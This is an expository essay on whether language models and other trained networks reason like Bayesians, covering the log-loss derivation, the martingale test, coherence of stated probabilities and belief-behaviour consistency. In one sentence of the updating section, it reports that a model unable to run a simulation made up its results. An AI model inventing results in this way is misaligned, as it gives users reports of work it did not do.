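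Choosing by the worst case can cause problems when new information arrives, as with the friend who had seen both the coin and the next object in the stranger's bag. Infra-Bayesianism solves this by still counting what would have happened if the friend had given the other answer. Suppose we plan to take the coin bet whatever our friend tells us, and they say no. Across both answers, the plan is worth $2.50 on average, whatever the probability of toothpaste. If we now refused the bet, we would be betting only when the answer was yes, and that plan could be worth as little as −$2.50. So we still bet, and have no reason to pay our friend to keep quiet.

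This rule violates separability. It also differs from conditionalising each probability function in the set and then choosing by the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that agents of this kind, called infra-Bayesian, do better in the worst case than ordinary reinforcement learning agents. As with the maximin chooser, the prior that fits an undominated policy could change from one finite problem to the next, so it would poorly predict what the agent will do in a new one.

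## Whether trained AI systems reason in a Bayesian way

The theorems establish only that some prior fits an undominated policy. A more direct argument applies to AI systems that learn by prediction, and it also identifies the prior. Developers first train language models by adjusting them to give higher probability to whatever comes next in a large collection of documents. In doing so, they minimise the log loss, another name for the logarithmic score. The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss makes the same predictions as a Bayesian whose prior is the mixture of sources in the training data.

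### Why minimising log loss leads to Bayesian predictions

Suppose we train a network on pairs of coin tosses. For each pair, we pick one of two coins at random and toss it twice. One coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. The network sees the first toss and gives a probability q that the second will be heads.

Out of 1,600 pairs, 800 start with heads. Of these, 600 come from the first coin, and 450 of them continue with heads. The other 200 come from the second coin, and 50 of them continue with heads. So heads follows heads in 500 cases out of 800, or 62.5%, and the network's average loss in these cases is

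−0.625 × ln(q) − 0.375 × ln(1 − q).

After one head, the expected log loss on the next flip is lowest when the predicted probability of heads, q, is 0.625, where the loss is 0.662. Answering 0.5 gives 0.693, and answering 0.75 gives 0.700. A Bayesian who started with equal priors for the two coins, which land heads 75% and 25% of the time, would also answer 0.625. The first coin's posterior is 75% after one head, so the probability of another head is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

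Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Let P(θ) be how often task θ comes up in training, and P(τ|θ) the probability that it generates the sequence τ. If a predictor gives τ the probability π(τ), its expected loss is

sum over θ and τ of P(θ) × P(τ|θ) × [−log π(τ)] = − sum over τ of P(τ) × log π(τ),

where P(τ) is the sum of P(θ) × P(τ|θ) over all tasks. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by

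sum over τ of P(τ) × log[P(τ)/π(τ)].

This excess is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if π and P are the same. The best predictor is therefore P itself, and its forecast for the next symbol is

P(next|past) = sum over θ of P(θ|past) × P(next|θ, past),

which averages the tasks' forecasts by their posterior probabilities. Nobody has to tell the network about θ or Bayes' theorem, because the training sequences already occur in the right proportions.

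This is the expected-accuracy argument for conditionalisation again, with training frequencies in place of someone's prior beliefs. It is a big improvement on "Bayesian for some prior" for step 4 of the argument for Bayesianism, because we can calculate what a network should predict if we know what it trained on.

### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation describes the best possible predictor. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) points out that the derivation applies to every kind of network and doesn't show whether any particular kind can represent or learn that predictor. Real networks have limited size and data, and training may stop well short of the optimum.

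It also constrains only the predictions that affect the training loss. A network trained on sequences of 20 tosses could predict anything for the 50th. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the true source is one of the training tasks. If we gave the network above a long run of tosses from a fair coin, even a perfect version would become nearly certain that the tosses came from one of its two training coins, like the person who was sure that a coin's chance of heads was either 30% or 75%.

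Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them to follow instructions and solve problems, and the best system for those later goals need not be the best predictor of text. Even the best predictor of text only has good probabilities for what a writer will write next. If we ask it for the chance of rain, the number it writes is part of the text, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that this number is a posterior probability.

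### Small networks on problems with known answers

To test the derivation, researchers use tasks for which they can calculate the exact posterior. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory. In the gambling tasks, the network chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts on each of 20 turns. The networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones, and the networks won about as much as a Bayesian player would. Training runs from different random starting points all converged on the same behaviour.

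Mikulik and colleagues also learned a translation between each network's memory and the statistics that a Bayesian would keep, such as the wins and losses on each machine. The translated states led to similar outputs. (The match between the states alone is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often did about as well on it.)

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) turned the derivation into a practical method. The method generates many artificial datasets from a prior and trains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict missing values in them. The trained network approximates Bayesian prediction under that prior. This works for any prior that can be sampled from, even if the exact calculation is intractable. TabPFN, a network of this kind, now gives the best results on small tables of real data.

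Agarwal and colleagues chose tasks with too many possibilities for a network to memorise. In one, each of 20 symbols stands for a different symbol, as in a simple cipher, and a transformer sees the pairs one at a time. After 15 pairs, the correct forecast for the next one gives 1/5 to each of the five unused symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such ciphers, and the transformer was trained on 100,000 of them. On new ciphers, the KL divergence of its forecasts from the correct ones averaged 0.0008. In another task, the network had to track a randomly generated machine with five hidden states, and the divergence was 0.0001.

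The type of network mattered a lot. Simple feed-forward networks of similar size did far worse. When the task was to recall which of 16 targets went with a given cue, a transformer got every answer right, a newer design called Mamba got 97.8%, and an LSTM, the type of recurrent network Mikulik and colleagues used, did no better than chance. The best predictor is the same for every network, so these differences come from what each network can represent and learn.

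### When the prior differs from the training mixture

A network can make nearly correct forecasts without having the prior we expect, because different posteriors can have the same average. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the whole posterior. They give a transformer a series of coin tosses, let it generate a long continuation, and record the share of heads in the full sequence. The spread of these shares over many continuations approximates the network's posterior for the coin's bias. Starting with no tosses gives its prior. For a transformer trained on coins with evenly spread biases, the recovered prior was close to even. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the recovered posterior was close to the exact one.

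The results differ when the training data contain a limited number of tasks. If every training sequence comes from one of eight coins, the best predictor treats any new coin as one of those eight. In earlier experiments, transformers stopped doing this as the number of tasks grew and began to behave as if any bias were possible, although this raised their loss on the training mixture. Aswadi and colleagues confirmed the change in the recovered posteriors for tasks involving urns, linear regression and sequences where each symbol depends on the one before. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network may approximate the wider prior early in training and the narrower one later.

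These networks still behave roughly like Bayesians, and their wider prior would help them with new tasks. But we couldn't have worked out that prior from the training mixture alone, because the loss function determines it only if training reaches the optimum.

Longer inputs can also change the updating rule. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on artificial estimation problems came very close to the exact Bayesian estimates. On inputs longer than those in training, its behaviour fitted a posterior with the likelihood raised to a power. Grünwald and van Ommen proposed the same modification for misspecified models, but nobody had built it into this transformer.

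### Belief states inside the network

If a machine with three hidden states generates a sequence of symbols, an observer's belief about its current state is three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. An ideal observer uses Bayes' rule to update this point after each new symbol. For one such machine, the points that the ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

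*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looked for this pattern in a transformer trained only to predict the machine's next symbol. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. A linear projection of those numbers onto a plane closely reproduced the fractal. Agarwal and colleagues found five clusters in the last layer of a Mamba network, one for each hidden state of its machine.

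This makes it less likely that the networks learned a collection of unrelated shortcuts. But finding a belief in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as they did in one experiment described below.

### Three ways to measure a language model's beliefs

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. We can treat these probabilities as the model's beliefs. We can also ask the model to write down a probability, or infer its beliefs from its choices.

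The three methods can disagree. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that a model has no single probability for an answer. The first token's probability may not match the answer the model would go on to write, and the probability is split among equivalent answers such as "yes", "Yes" and "that's right". *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore checks models' stated and internal beliefs against Bayes' rule separately.

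### Token probabilities and the martingale test

One test uses the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Someone who follows Laplace's rule and has seen ten heads gives the next toss an 11/12 chance of heads. If it lands heads, their forecast rises to 12/13, and if it lands tails, it falls to 11/13. The average is

11/12 × 12/13 + 1/12 × 11/13 = 11/12,

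the same as the current forecast. For exchangeable data, the forecast for the next observation must also equal the forecast for the one after it, and for every later one. This is called the martingale property.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested language models for Bayesian reasoning by showing them 50 simulated coin tosses and having them generate more. If a model's later tosses contain more heads on average than its first one, its forecasts have drifted without any new evidence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted. When the data were numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) follows up by reading the token probabilities directly instead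 of estimating them from samples.

Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian. But by the chain-rule argument, any model's token probabilities amount to conditionalising some prior over text. The test shows that this prior isn't exchangeable. That might be reasonable for a list of digits found on the internet, where the pattern could change at any point, but it is a fault when we know that order is irrelevant. In Falck and colleagues' example, a company uses a model to fill in the missing patients in a drug trial, and the result depends on which patient it fills in first.

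Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested how far new evidence moves token probabilities. For instance, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentence with Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned liking social observers. By Bayes' rule, the log odds should change by the log of the likelihood ratio. They measured this ratio by putting the sentence about the author first and comparing the probability of the remark after each version.

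Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between the required and actual changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 with 14.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The changes were too small in all the models. In those for which the paper lists figures, the average change was 30% to 48% of the required one. At that rate, evidence that should multiply the odds by 18 would multiply them by about 2.3 to 4.

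Some of this gap may not be an error. People may name the author first in some situations and second in others, so even a perfect predictor of text could fail this test slightly. But the order of two sentences is unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than half.

### Whether stated probabilities are coherent

Most users see only the probabilities that a model writes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate conversation. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, such as "in the lowest range" and "not in the lowest range". They then scored each model by its largest guaranteed betting loss per dollar of total stakes. On this measure, believing both A and not-A to degree 0.6 gives a score of 0.1.

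The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.002, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 0.199. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined.

In further tests of GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the incoherence, in some cases by a factor of ten. A remark that pulls every answer towards 70% would have this effect, because it raises the combined probability of an event and its opposite. 95% of the answers were identical each time Andrews and Sarkar asked, so randomness wasn't the main cause. When they asked about all 14 events in one message, the incoherence almost disappeared.

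Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events, such as a film's score on a review site. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke most of the basic rules tested in over half of cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10%, and Gemma failed in only one of 30 cases.

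Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a harder rule. Suppose a model thinks that a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the source's report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The model should then give the report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the calculated one. Asking some questions in three different wordings helped to separate lasting inconsistency from random variation:

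| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Average error against the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (not detected) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (could be zero) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (could be zero) | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

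The figures are differences in log odds. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives more weight to large gaps and is calculated from fewer questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9.

In Potash's tests, the probabilities of A and not-A almost always added up to 1, even in separate conversations. The newer models may partly explain the difference from Filbry and colleagues' results, but the questions were also easier to answer consistently because Potash's prompts contained all the relevant information, and often every number. The gaps were largest when the evidence was verbal and a claim depended on several others, averaging 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

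For every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. We can therefore use inconsistency to identify unreliable answers when we don't know the correct ones.

### Whether stated beliefs follow the evidence

Filbry and colleagues also used an invented science to test updating. A model receives a prior over eight kinds of protein, the probabilities of various experimental results for each kind, and the results so far. It then outputs a posterior and chooses the next experiment.

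The models' posteriors were poor when they had to answer immediately. By the end, they gave the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Three of the models produced nearly exact posteriors when they could write out their reasoning first, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout.

In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose to use a simulation, but it could not run one and made up the results. Once Filbry and colleagues let it execute code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

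A model that reasons this way is using Bayes' rule as a method, as a statistician would, which is different from having beliefs that automatically change as the rule requires. The method also depends on someone supplying the prior and the likelihoods. In a version of Twenty Questions, models had to judge for themselves how well each animal fitted the answers. Reasoning helped a lot, but only Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for as many as ten questions.

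### Whether choices fit the stated beliefs

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number can explain both what a model says about a case and what it does. The study used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a degree of belief from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

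The method requires the chance of an action to rise steadily with the inferred belief, a condition taken from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). The inferred belief explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the other responses for the most capable models, and much less for weaker ones.

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins 2 units if a patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking if the probability of illness is above 1/3, and the same threshold applies to ordering a test if missing an illness is twice as bad as testing unnecessarily. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, but GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the correct threshold in every version. For the best models, one stated probability predicted their choices over 90% as well as all their other responses combined.

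The same model can have different beliefs in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. It may therefore be better to attribute a belief to a model in a particular conversation than to the model in general.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

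Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and learn after each round which one the user preferred. Two copies of Gemma 2 9B received extra training, one on the user's true choices and the other on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong. The copy trained on the program's recommendations later agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true choices. The original model was close to chance (33%).

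The log-loss derivation implies that unlimited training on the true choices should also produce Bayesian predictions, so the difference shows how far limited training can fall short of the optimum. In an early round, the user's true choice may depend on preferences nobody could have guessed yet, whereas the program recommends what the evidence supports.

Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained models, with greater accuracy for the model that had learned from the program. When they altered that model's beliefs, its recommendations partly changed to match. Copying its beliefs into the other model made the other model more Bayesian, but still less so than the model the beliefs came from. So at least some of the advantage of learning from the program comes from beliefs that the model uses.

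All their test sets were about flights, so the results don't show whether the training helps with other problems. Linlu Qiu and colleagues, who created the models, reported in an earlier paper that the training did carry over to other tasks.

### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Several of these studies support step 2 of the argument, the claim that capable reasoners meet the theorems' conditions. Imran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between how well a model's updates followed Bayes' rule and the logarithm of its size, though their largest model had under 15 billion parameters. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Smolin and Wilder's results also improved with general capability.

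More capable models are not always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15 models Andrews and Sarkar tested, ahead of much stronger ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in their coin test, and that GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model. They suggest that later training to follow instructions may be the cause. More reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence either. In Potash's study, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 40 times as much reasoning per answer as GPT-6.1 Sol and was no more coherent. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that the coherence of models' preferences did not increase with size across 16 models.

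A system can therefore be highly capable and still fail these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a correct simulation to approximate a difficult posterior, yet it often contradicted itself when related questions came in separate conversations. A model's answers in separate conversations come from the same training, but it gives each one without seeing the others, so nothing makes them fit together exactly, even if each is sensible. Step 2 is much more plausible for one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers, than for everything a model says to different users.

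Training could in principle remove these contradictions, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better Brier score whatever happens. But the benefit is often tiny. The coherent forecasts nearest to 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806, and switching to them is guaranteed to improve the total score by only 0.0004. The models' average score on a single forecast was about 0.2, so learning slightly more about stocks would help far more than removing the contradiction. For Mistral Small 3.2, becoming coherent would improve the total for each set of 14 forecasts by at least 0.04 on average. Training for accuracy is therefore a much stronger reason to expect large contradictions to disappear than small ones.
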